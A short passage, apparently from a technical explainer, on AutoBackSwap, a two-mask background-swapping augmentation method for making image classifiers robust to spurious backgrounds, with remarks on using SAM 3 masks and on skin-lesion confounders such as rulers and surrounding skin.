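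*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes AutoBackSwap, an augmentation method that uses two masks for each image. A tight mask cuts out the object with as little background as possible. A looser mask removes the object from the scene, leaving as little of it as possible, and a generative model fills the hole. The program then rotates, resizes and moves the object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. Using two masks addresses augmentation's main weakness in the half-mask test, where part of the old cue remained in every copy.

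Automatic masks are most useful when the segmentation model can find the object but can't tell the classes apart. If it can recognise the classes by name, a separate classifier may be unnecessary. One comparison method in the AutoBackSwap study classifies images without one by giving SAM 3 the class names and choosing the one whose mask covers the largest area. That could work for waterbirds and landbirds, but a model that can outline a mole may not be able to tell whether it is malignant.

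For skin lesions, an automatic outline of the mole would have another advantage over a mask of the coloured patch, because penalising or replacing everything outside the outline would cover rulers and dark corners as well as patches, even if nobody had identified them as confounders. But it would also remove the surrounding skin, which may contain real evidence about the lesion.
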